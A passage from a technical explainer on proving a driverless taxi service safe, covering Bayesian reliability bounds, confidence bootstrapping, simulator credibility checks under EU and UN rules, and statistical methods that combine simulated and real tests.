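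On the road, the cost of driving limits how often a company can test a new version. In simulation it could test one every night, so a record of every attempt matters more. Larger tests also make it less likely that a version well above the risk threshold passes by chance. A version with a risk 20% above the threshold would pass the 30-million-mile test 2.7% of the time, but it would pass a test of 200,000 simulated conflicts, judged by the 95% bound, less than once in 10,000 attempts. A version only just above the threshold would still pass about 5% of the time, however large the test.

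### Conservative Bayesian inference

None of these calculations use what the company knew before the test. For example, the car may have a simple backup system that stops it when the learned system fails, and engineers may have checked that backup thoroughly. A Bayesian assessor can take this into account, but needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify such a prior, so assessors often choose one that is mathematically convenient. When a test has few or no failures, the result can depend heavily on the shape of that prior.

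Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. In the version that Zhao and colleagues present, the assessor supplies two things:

- a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε;
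- a lowest possible failure rate, since even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.

The assessor wants to know how probable it is, after n miles without a failure, that the rate is at or below a limit p, which is higher than ε. The worst prior puts all its probability at two points. The share θ goes at ε itself, because a clean record supports that rate less than any lower one. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, because a clean record would count more strongly against any higher rate. Moving probability to a rate between ε and p would only help the system's case. Bayes' theorem then gives

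P(rate ≤ p) ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, p is the US death rate and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's classical test. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

For the taxi company's threshold and a goal of 10⁻⁹ serious-injury crashes per mile, the formula gives 7.5 million miles for an assessor who starts 90% sure, 30 million for one who starts 50% sure, and 52 million for one who starts 10% sure. Starting 90% sure saves 22 million miles compared with the classical test, so the company needs good evidence for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults.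 Simulation results can also support the belief, but the company must not then count them again as test evidence.

A single crash greatly increases the mileage this method requires. Suppose the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or one serious-injury crash per 10 billion miles. For the assessor who starts 90% sure, one crash raises the requirement from 7.5 million miles to 77 million, whereas in the classical test it rises from 30 million to 47 million. After a crash, the worst prior puts the 90% at the lowest possible rate, where a crash is very unlikely, so the crash is strong evidence against the belief that the service is safe. An assessor could reduce this effect by justifying more detailed beliefs about how low the rate might be.

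The calculation also can't support a bound below the engineering goal, no matter how long the system runs without failure, because the assessor has made no claim about lower rates. The worst prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for estimating the average failure rate gives overconfident answers about whether the rate is below a limit, and that the worst prior for the limit question gives overconfident estimates of the average.

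### A new version or a new city

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a retrained system or the same system in a different city. The assessor adds a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to reach 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million miles if they are 99% sure and about 170 million if they are 80% sure.

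At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The old version's assessment relied on a 90% belief that it met the engineering goal, while the new version's relies only on a weaker belief about how it compares with the old one. For a learned system, even 99% is a strong claim, since retraining can introduce errors on cases that the old model got right.

A very long clean record for the old version can also make the new version harder to approve. Once the record is long enough, the worst case is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is worse, and more miles with the old version don't help rule that out.

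### Confidence bootstrapping

A company can also start by trying to show only that a serious failure is unlikely in the next few months, rather than that the system's failure rate is low enough for years of service. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) studies this approach, called confidence bootstrapping. Limited initial confidence in the system's safety justifies a short period of operation, and if nothing goes wrong, the clean record justifies a longer one.

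In the simplest model, the assessor supplies only a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults and will never cause a mishap. If it has faults, the worst case is a failure rate low enough for the system to have survived so far but high enough to make a failure likely soon. The table shows the prior probability needed to be confident that the next period will pass without a mishap. Each period is an amount of operation, such as a number of miles driven.

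| Next period, as a multiple of operation so far | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts 92% sure that a system has no dangerous faults can, after a mishap-free period of operation, be 95% confident that the system will run for five times as long again without a mishap. But if the next period is a hundred times as long as the record so far, the record adds very little, and the assessor must start almost as confident as they want to end up.

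A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In this example, one clean year would clear a fleet of constant size for five more years. If the company instead adds cars at a steady rate from the start, total mileage grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its past value after √6 (about 2.45) times as long. One clean year then clears the fleet for only about another 17 months. Five clean years would clear this growing fleet for another 7.2 years, or for 5.8 if production doubles at the end of those five years.

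Bishop and colleagues also give an example for cars on public roads, where few people would believe that the software has no faults. Their assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is no more than one per 100 million km, a rate low enough to ignore in a short trial, and wants 90% confidence of no accident. One car drives for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. If there has been no accident, the nine cars can drive for about 4.3 more months.

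A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it disproves the belief that the system would never cause one. The method is therefore unsuitable for the taxi company's whole service. At the forecast rate, 100 cars driving a combined 22 million miles a year would have a 67% chance of at least one serious-injury crash in the first year, even though the service met its threshold. The chance in the first million miles is only about 5%, so the company could use the method for a small trial, such as ten cars driving that distance in about five and a half months.

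Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the system nor its use changes. An update breaks this assumption unless the company can show that the update does no harm. The prior can also be badly wrong. Their example is the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, despite expensive development and checking.

### The 1993 limits and what simulation changes

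*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates that some systems require. Both addressed requirements such as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Demonstrating that limit with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would still need more than 300 years.

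Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether Bayesian methods could avoid the problem. They concluded that an assessor who wants confidence about a period far longer than the test must get most of that confidence from prior belief, as in the last row of the bootstrapping table. Butler and Finelli considered building a system from several independently written programs, so that it would fail only if all of them failed together. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the programs failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

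Their objection also applies to a method in the EU guidance. Ciuffo and colleagues describe dividing a risk limit among several weaknesses that must coincide to cause harm, and testing for each separately. For a taxi with a camera and a laser scanner, showing at 95% confidence that each sensor misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials per sensor without a miss. Showing that both sensors miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million takes about 3 million. This reduction in trials depends entirely on the sensors' misses being independent, which Ciuffo and colleagues ask the manufacturer to establish from the system's design.

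Aviation authorities have responded to these limits by relying on the rigour of software development, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues point out that the nuclear systems usually have less extreme targets because each is one of several layers of protection.

The taxi company's threshold is also less strict, at 2,500 times the aviation limit per hour, and simulation makes the necessary testing quick. The test that needed 194 million road miles, with up to 12 serious-injury crashes, corresponds to about 19,400 simulated conflicts with up to 12 crashes of any kind. The company simulated ten times as many conflicts. If its taxi were exactly at the threshold, it would be expected to crash about 200 times, and the chance of 100 crashes or fewer would be less than one in a trillion.

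This speed depends on the simulator and the other inputs to the forecast being right, and the 1993 argument still applies to those assumptions. If the simulator leaves out a kind of serious-injury crash that happens once in 10 million miles, the company would need to drive 30 million real miles without such a crash to rule out that rate at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on real roads.

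The taxi company chooses 95% confidence and uses the bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. With this much simulation, the confidence level makes little difference, since the bound would be 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ at 70% and 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ at 99%. The company knows the frequency of conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists only roughly, and an error in that frequency could have a much larger effect.

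## Checking whether the simulator can be trusted for the claim

The taxi company's upper confidence bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile accounts for chance in which conflicts the company sampled, but not for simulator error. Simulator error is the difference between the failure probability in simulation and in the real world. If pedestrians are easier to detect in the simulator than on the road, the forecast will be too low.

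No simulator is realistic in every respect, so engineers judge its realism for a stated use. Suppose a simulator gives the driving software the exact position of every pedestrian. It may be excellent for testing how the taxi brakes for a pedestrian it knows about, but it can't test whether the taxi would detect one in heavy rain, because the software is always given the pedestrian's position. A credibility assessment is a documented check that a simulator is accurate enough for the claim it is used to support.

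### Where simulators go wrong

Simulated camera images and laser scans often leave out water on the lens, glare from a wet road or the weak reflection from dark clothing. A perception network may also react to small differences in texture that people don't notice, so an image that looks realistic to a person may not be realistic enough. To find such errors, the company can recreate a recorded scene in the simulator and compare the distance at which the network first detects the pedestrian in each version.

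Errors in simulated vehicle dynamics cause errors in stopping distance. Suppose the simulated taxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the real one, on worn tyres, manages only 7. Braking from 50 km/h, the simulated taxi stops in 12.1 metres and the real one in 13.8. The real taxi would still be travelling at about 18 km/h when it hit a pedestrian standing just beyond the simulated stopping point.

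Timing matters almost as much. A simulator can pause the world while the driving software works out its next move, but on the road everything keeps moving. If the on-board computer takes 0.1 seconds longer than the simulator assumes, the taxi travels another 1.4 metres at 50 km/h before it brakes. The company can find these delays in the real car's time-stamped logs and should look at the longest ones, since a computer that is usually fast may slow down when it overheats or the street is crowded.

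Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. If simulated drivers give way too readily, the gaps they leave and how hard they brake will differ from those in recorded traffic. Replaying the recordings doesn't solve the problem, because recorded vehicles can't respond to the taxi. If the taxi brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the vehicle behind may hit it where a real driver would have slowed down.

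Engineers can locate an error by running the same scenario in two test set-ups that differ in one part. Ciuffo and colleagues describe the main set-ups.

| Test set-up | Driving software | On-board computer | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware in the loop | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
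| Replay of sensor recordings | Real | Simulated | None | Recorded |
| Test track | Real | Real | Real | Staged |

Set-ups with the same name can test different parts of a system. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, engineers can stimulate the car's sensors directly, feed in raw sensor data, or send the car a list of nearby objects. A test that uses the list bypasses the sensors and the perception software, even though a real car is driving.

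### A credibility assessment, step by step

Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what a manufacturer must document before it can use simulation results to get a driverless vehicle approved. The March 2026 amendment left this part unchanged. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest ways to meet the requirements, but their guidance is voluntary.

The manufacturer first states what it is testing and how the results will support its case. The taxi company makes the demanding claim that its simulator can estimate the probability of a crash per conflict, for one version of the software, throughout the operational design domain. Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish four uses of a simulator: helping engineers develop the system, choosing critical cases for physical tests, replacing some physical tests, and replacing all of them. The regulation does not allow the last use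 in approval testing. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h.

The manufacturer then lists its assumptions and explains how they limit the simulator's use. The taxi company might assume that the lenses are clean and that pedestrians don't turn back halfway across the road. The manufacturer must also justify how much disagreement between simulation and reality it will tolerate. The regulation gives no figure for this. Ciuffo and colleagues think it is practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every combination of tools, because simulators vary so much.

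Verification checks that the simulator's code does what its designers intended. For example, a simulator calculates motion in short time steps, so engineers can halve the step and see whether the results change. The regulation also requires a sensitivity analysis, in which the manufacturer varies the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the results most. If a 5% change in tyre grip alters the number of crashes by 30%, and a 5% change in the taxi's weight alters it by 1%, the company should focus on measuring grip.

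The company next validates the simulator against the real world by running the same scenario on a track and in simulation, then comparing measurements such as detection rates, speeds over time and when braking starts. It should use different tests for validation than for calibration, since adjusting a model until it matches a set of tests guarantees some agreement with them.

Comparing only the final outcome can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the simulator still overstates the taxi's braking, at 8 instead of 7 metres per second squared, but also starts braking 0.124 seconds too late. At 50 km/h, the simulated and real taxis stop in the same place, so the simulator appears perfect. At 70 km/h, the simulated taxi stops about a metre too soon, which makes the real one look safer than it is. The company would find both errors if it checked the brakes and the delay separately. It also needs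 to test the whole simulator because, as Ciuffo and colleagues point out, parts that are accurate on their own can give wrong results when software combines them.

The company then measures the average disagreement, its spread and the worst cases. The regulation requires the manufacturer to work out how uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, and to add a safety margin where necessary. One way to estimate these effects is to run the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Measurement error limits how much accuracy the company can demonstrate. For example, if it measures stopping distance only to within half a metre, it cannot show that its simulator is accurate to 10 centimetres.

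These results define the range of conditions in which the simulator is valid, called the "envelope" in the regulation. If the paired tests covered speeds up to 60 km/h, a simulated conflict at 90 km/h is weak evidence, even if it looks plausible.

The manufacturer must store every simulator version it used for certification and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. If a model includes random elements, the manufacturer must also be able to repeat a run exactly. An update to the driving software can require new paired tests even if the simulator stays the same, because flaws in the simulated images that didn't affect the old perception network may affect a retrained one.

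All this evidence goes into what the regulation calls a simulation handbook. The approval authority can audit the handbook and carry out its own physical tests.

### The UN rules and the ISO standard

UN Regulation No. 185, which governments can still block by objecting, extends the credibility requirement beyond simulation. It requires evidence from a combination of virtual, track and real-world tests, and the manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible and fit for purpose, according to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 2026). A track test can also mislead, for instance if a dummy pedestrian reflects radar differently from a person.

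According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a guidance document for the regulation, dated 13 November 2026, covers test environments. The drafting group has more to do on this subject. In October, the European Commission gave it a list of credibility and testing provisions that the first version had left out or that needed more work.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a standard method for this kind of check, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. It covers a simulator's performance, how its developers built it, and how people use it. To apply the method, the taxi company would show that the simulator's results match physical tests, that its developers controlled and checked their changes, and that the testers stay within its valid range. A simulator could pass the first two checks and still produce a worthless estimate if the testers used it for conditions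 that nobody had checked.

Highways News describes the standard as support for an application under Regulation No. 185, not a replacement for the regulation's requirements. A manufacturer that follows the standard would still have to persuade the approval authority that its simulator is accurate enough for the particular claim.

### Ordinary tests and rare crashes

The biggest weakness of these assessments is that companies run most paired tests in ordinary conditions, while the risk estimate depends mostly on rare ones. The table shows 400 invented paired tests with pedestrians. The third column shows how much later the real taxi detected the pedestrian than the simulated taxi did. The last column breaks down the 30 pedestrian and cyclist crashes in the company's 200,000 simulated conflicts.

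| Conditions | Paired tests | Average extra delay in reality | Simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 300 | 0.02 seconds | 5 |
| Wet, daylight | 60 | 0.05 seconds | 4 |
| Dry, night | 36 | 0.10 seconds | 9 |
| Rain at night | 4 | 0.40 seconds | 12 |
| All | 400 | 0.04 seconds | 30 |

If the company tolerated an average delay of up to 0.1 seconds, its simulator would pass. But only 1% of the paired tests took place in rain at night, compared with 40% of these crashes. Since pedestrians and cyclists account for 60% of the forecast harm, about a quarter of the total forecast depends on conditions that the company has checked four times. In those four tests, the real taxi travelled an average of 5.6 metres further at 50 km/h than the simulated one before it detected the pedestrian.

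Four tests would not be enough even if they had all gone well. If the simulator were badly wrong in half of all rainy-night cases, four tests would still have a 6% chance of showing no problem.

The regulation requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios. That is the right aim, but the regulation does not explain how to demonstrate it. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that validation has a limited scope and that real-world data are hard to get, which is partly why the assessment also covers matters such as staff training and documentation. Good management makes careless mistakes less likely, but it is not evidence that the simulated rain is accurate.

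The company can't check the crash probability directly either. At 5 × 10⁻⁴ per conflict, 400 physical tests drawn at random from real conflicts would produce 0.2 crashes on average. So it has to compare the simulator with physical tests on quantities it can measure in every test, such as detection distance and braking, and infer that the simulator also combines them correctly in the rare cases that end in a crash.

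A better plan is to choose paired tests according to how much each condition contributes to the forecast. The company could use a track with artificial rain, and restage some of the simulated crashes with dummies. Restaging them would show whether they are realistic, but it couldn't reveal crashes that the simulator wrongly leaves out, so the company should also restage conflicts in which the simulated taxi only just stopped in time. It should record the simulator's prediction before each physical test, so that nobody can adjust the simulator afterwards and count the result as a success.

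### Simulators that are themselves learned

A learned simulator generates sensor data or traffic with a neural network trained on recordings. It can be more realistic than a hand-built one, but it may share its training data with the driving system. If the recordings contain very few wheelchair users, the simulator may rarely generate them or may make them move like cyclists, and the driving system may handle real ones badly. The simulated tests would not expose the problem. Comparing the simulator with recordings held back from training would not expose it either, if those recordings came from the same cars and also contained very few wheelchair users.

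In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a version of Veo, a model that generates video, as a learned simulator to predict how well a two-armed robot would do on five tasks with eight versions of its control software. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials and report that the simulator accurately predicted the versions' relative performance, including in unfamiliar scenes.

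Relative performance is useful for choosing between versions, but it is not enough for a release decision. A simulator that underestimated every version's failure rate by half would still rank them correctly. The taxi company has to compare an absolute rate with its threshold, so it would need much stronger evidence. The failures that matter to it are also far rarer than failures in ordinary robot tasks, and 1,600 trials could provide little information about them.

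Training the simulator on other data can reduce the overlap. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a broad range of videos. The simulator can generate camera and laser data for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. This helps Waymo find out how its software might react, but the company can't check the generated laser data against recordings of those events from its cars.

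Rules and standards still lag behind newer simulation methods and driving systems. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driverless car company that contributed to the ISO standard, told Highways News that he hoped the standard would develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. Japan has asked the UN drafting group to consider end-to-end driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include limited visibility into how these systems make decisions and difficulty reproducing their behaviour. A tester also cannot bypass the perception stage by sending such a system a list of objects.

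### The diabetes simulator

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator for a limited claim. It allowed UVA/Padova, a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, to replace the animal trials that developers used to run before testing automated insulin controllers on people. These controllers use readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the dose for people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin from outside the body. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours.

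*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev et al., 2009) describes the simulator. It uses equations for how the body absorbs and uses glucose and insulin, and has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) whose characteristics vary about as much as those of real patients. Separate models reproduce the errors of particular glucose sensors and the way pumps deliver insulin. The developers showed that the simulator reproduced the changes in blood sugar observed after meals in people with type 1 diabetes.

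The FDA accepted the simulator for deciding whether a controller was ready for human trials. Nobody claimed that it could show how often a controller would harm patients in everyday use. The virtual patients let developers reject bad controllers quickly, and doctors would still monitor the people in the first trials.

The early simulator was weakest at low blood sugar, where accuracy mattered most. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man et al., 2014) describes a new version that models low blood sugar better. It accounts for how insulin's effect changes when glucose falls below a certain level, and it adds glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The original had passed its tests on meals, but an insulin overdose leads to the low levels that the developers later had to remodel. The taxi company has the same difficulty with rain at night.

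Human trials were still essential. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared 112 people using a controller developed from University of Virginia research with 56 people using a sensor and a pump without it. The controller used an engineered algorithm, not a learned one. Its users spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61% before the trial, while the other group stayed at 59%.

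No one in the trial had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But 112 people over six months is 56 years of use, which, by the formula for a failure-free test, rules out only rates above about 5 episodes per 100 years of use. One person using the controller developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after the tube that delivers insulin under the skin failed. A simulator that modelled only the body and a working pump would not have predicted this.

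### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that gives the medical device industry a general method for deciding how much evidence a simulator needs. The developer states the question to be answered and the simulator's exact role in answering it, which the standard calls the context of use. The developer then considers how much the decision depends on the simulator and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The greater these two factors are together, the stronger the evidence must be.

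The diabetes simulator fits this reasoning, although the FDA accepted it ten years before the standard appeared. It strongly influenced whether a human trial could start, but supervision limited the harm a wrong prediction could do. Using the same simulator to approve a controller for unsupervised use at home would have required far more evidence.

Ciuffo and colleagues recommend a similar method from NASA, which grades a simulator's influence by how much other evidence is available. The grade is highest when there are no test data from the real system or a similar one and no results from another credible simulation. The method also grades the consequences of an error, and the worst category is for errors that could kill or permanently disable someone. The company can do little about the consequences, but it can reduce the simulator's influence by doing more physical tests.

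Neither method sets a pass mark, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a simulator is good enough. V&V 40 also suits models built from physical or biological equations better than learned ones. The FDA's 2023 guidance on simulation for medical devices draws on V&V 40 and excludes standalone machine-learning models.

The taxi company's forecast is its main evidence for release, and an error could kill people, so the company needs strong evidence that its simulator is accurate. It accepts the simulator for conflicts with vehicles, and for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists in daylight or on dry nights. It does not accept the simulator for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists in rain at night, where the real taxi detected people 0.4 seconds late. The company plans to run the 100 more paired tests it needs in those conditions before it can correct the estimate. Until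 then, the forecast can support only a service that stops when it rains after dark.

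## Correcting the risk estimate for simulator error

The taxi company has an upper confidence bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile, but its simulator makes pedestrians too easy to detect in rain at night. The company has to work out how much higher the real crash rate could be than the simulated one.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) split the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts:

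simulated estimate − real estimate = (simulated estimate − true simulated rate) + (true simulated rate − true real rate) + (true real rate − real estimate).

The outer two brackets are sampling errors, which shrink as the company runs more simulations and more real tests. The middle bracket is simulator error, which stays the same until somebody changes the simulator. Suppose the taxi crashes in 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ of real conflicts but in only 5 × 10⁻⁴ of simulated ones. With 20 million simulated conflicts, the 95% interval would run from about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is very narrow but doesn't include the real crash rate.

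The company can therefore write the real risk as

real risk = simulated risk + (real risk − simulated risk).

Simulation can supply the first term as precisely as the company likes, but only real data can put a limit on the difference.

### Bounding the gap directly

Engineers often design a robot's controller with a simple mathematical model, then find that the robot moves differently. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate a limit on this kind of difference. If the robot is in state x (its position and heading, for example) and receives control input u, the gap function γ satisfies

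|average next state in a detailed simulator − next state in the simple model| ≤ γ(x, u).

The limit can be tight where the model is good and loose where it is poor. The method finds it in three steps:

1. Choose N states, spaced so that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. In each state, try each of M control inputs. Run the detailed simulator for one time step K times and average the results.
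3. Fit a smooth function that lies above all the observed differences, and add margins for the states in between and for random variation.

The result is γ(x, u) = Lε + fitted function + δ, where L limits how quickly behaviour can change between neighbouring states and δ accounts for randomness. An engineer needs to know or estimate L and have an upper limit on the variance of the random outcomes.

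Collecting the data takes N × M × K one-step runs, and this number grows very quickly. With three state variables of 20 values each, ten control inputs, and margins for randomness of a tenth of a standard deviation, keeping the chance of error at 5% requires about 6,000 repeats of each combination, or 480 million runs in total. A fourth variable, also with 20 values, would raise this to 9.6 billion. The 5% applies to each combination of state and input separately, but a taxi passes through hundreds of states in a single conflict.

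Sangeerth and colleagues show why the randomness matters. They used a controller from an earlier method that ignored the randomness to steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, from the same starting point in 1,000 simulated runs. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of them.

However, they compare two computer models and assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality. To bound the gap between its simulator and the road, the taxi company would have to replace the detailed simulator with a real car and repeat each manoeuvre thousands of times. It would also need to describe each state in a few numbers, which is possible for a wheeled robot but not for everything a taxi's cameras see.

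Where the company can't measure a gap between the simulator and reality, it can assume the worst case. He and colleagues suggest this for people who react to the system, within limits set by the law and by knowledge of how people behave. The estimate would then tend to overstate the risk, perhaps by so much that no taxi could pass.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

The company's paired tests show how far the simulator is off on average, and the company can use that to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a technique called prediction-powered inference:

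corrected estimate = average of N simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over n pairs.

Suppose the taxi company counts how often its car brakes late and runs 200 paired tests, with these invented results.

| | Simulated taxi brakes late | Simulated taxi brakes in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real taxi brakes late | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Real taxi brakes in time | 2 | 174 | 176 |
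| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The real taxi brakes late in 12% of the tests and the simulated one in 9%, so the correction is 3 percentage points. In another 10,000 simulated conflicts, the simulated taxi brakes late 8% of the time. The corrected estimate is therefore 11%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 200 real tests alone would give 12%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The company would need about 420 real tests to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

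The simulator does not have to be right on average, because the pairs measure its bias. For the method to save real tests, though, the simulated taxi has to brake late in mostly the same cases as the real one. The older method of control variates makes this explicit by multiplying the simulated results by a number β:

estimate = average of (real − β × simulated) over n pairs + β × average of k further simulated results.

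Setting β to 0 ignores the simulator, and setting it to 1 gives prediction-powered inference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value of β and the variance that results:

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of one real result,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the late-braking example, ρ is 0.74 and the best β is 0.83. However many simulations the company runs, it still needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many real tests as it would without a simulator. That is 45% of them in this example, 75% if ρ is 0.5 and 19% if it is 0.9.

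Reductions in the number of real trials have been modest in practice. Badithela and colleagues tested two learned controllers for robots that handle objects and needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach similar bounds. They also describe a case where the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation gave no benefit. Luo and colleagues reduced the variance of their estimates in tests with a driving dataset, a driving simulator used to predict real driving, and a four-legged robot. They also trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation with real results considerably, but the pairs used to train the model can't also go into the estimate.

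Badithela and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the test conditions are drawn independently from those the robot will meet, the real trials are chosen at random from among those test conditions, and the scores have a known minimum and maximum. Because the taxi company is adding paired tests in rain at night, a single average over all its tests would give rainy nights too much weight. The company must instead calculate a separate correction for each kind of condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs.

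Pairs are also hard to get after an update, when the company has real results for the old software and simulated results for the new. *X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to this situation by training a model to stand in for the missing pairs. This can reduce the number of real tests needed only if the old results help predict the new ones, and retraining the software can make them less predictive.

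A company can create pairs from recordings instead. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) resets a simulator to each recorded state and repeats the recorded action, although it does this to train a system, not to approve one. Resetting the simulator is harder for a street scene than for a robot whose state consists only of its joint positions and speeds, because the street scene also includes what a pedestrian intends to do next, which no recording contains.

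### Testing a new version on the current version's data

A company that already runs a safe service can also use real data from that service. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for deciding whether a new version trained in simulation (the candidate) may replace the current one (the baseline). The test uses only recordings of the baseline in real use, so the candidate harms nobody while the company is deciding.

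Dejavu needs both versions to choose their actions at random with known probabilities. Suppose that, at a certain junction, the baseline waits 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time, while the candidate would wait 60% and go 40%. A recording in which the baseline went gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and one in which it waited gets 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The weighted recordings then contain the candidate's mix of choices. For a run with many choices, the weights multiply:

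weight = product over all steps of (candidate's probability of the action ÷ baseline's probability of the action).

This method applies importance sampling to the system's own actions, whereas the company earlier applied it to traffic. It doesn't require a model of how pedestrians and other drivers respond, because the recordings contain their real responses. In expectation, the average weighted harm in the recordings equals the harm the candidate would cause. A bad simulator therefore doesn't make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass, though it does produce worse candidates, which either need more data to pass or fail altogether.

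The test then needs an upper bound on the average harm. An ordinary 95% bound is valid only for an amount of data fixed in advance, but the company would like to check after every batch of recordings and stop as soon as the result is good enough. Dejavu gets a bound that allows this from an imaginary bet. For each possible average m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true average is lower. After a run with harm Y, on a scale from 0 to 1, the capital becomes

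new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y)),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the gambler rules out any m for which the capital reaches 20. The upper bound is the highest m not yet ruled out, and it holds at every sample size at once.

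The candidate replaces the baseline when

upper bound + allowance for harm after the recording ends ≤ limit.

If this doesn't happen within a set amount of data, the company refuses the candidate. It can also refuse early if the candidate looks unlikely to pass in time.

A company that updates its software for years will run many such tests, and their chances of error add up. Dejavu sets one error budget for all of them. In its simplest form, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget. These shares soon become tiny, so when a test promotes a candidate, Dejavu passes that test's share on to the next test. This is valid because, if the promoted candidate was safe, the test did not use up its share. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors can't make it fail again. After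 refusing a candidate, the company can reuse the recordings to test the next one.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each. They set the lifetime budget at 7.5% and allowed another 2.5% for the chance that the first version was unsafe, so the chance that any deployed version exceeds the limit should be at most 10%.

| Benchmark | Cause of harm (1 point per step) | Limit on total harm | Average steps of real use consumed | Retained weight |
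|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | A running robot exceeds 3.21 metres per second | 5 | 9.57 million of 10 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | A robot enters a hazard on the way to its goal | 8 | 8.65 million of 10 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | An agent steps on an icy tile on a 4 × 4 grid | 1.4 | 0.80 million of 1 million | 0.98 |

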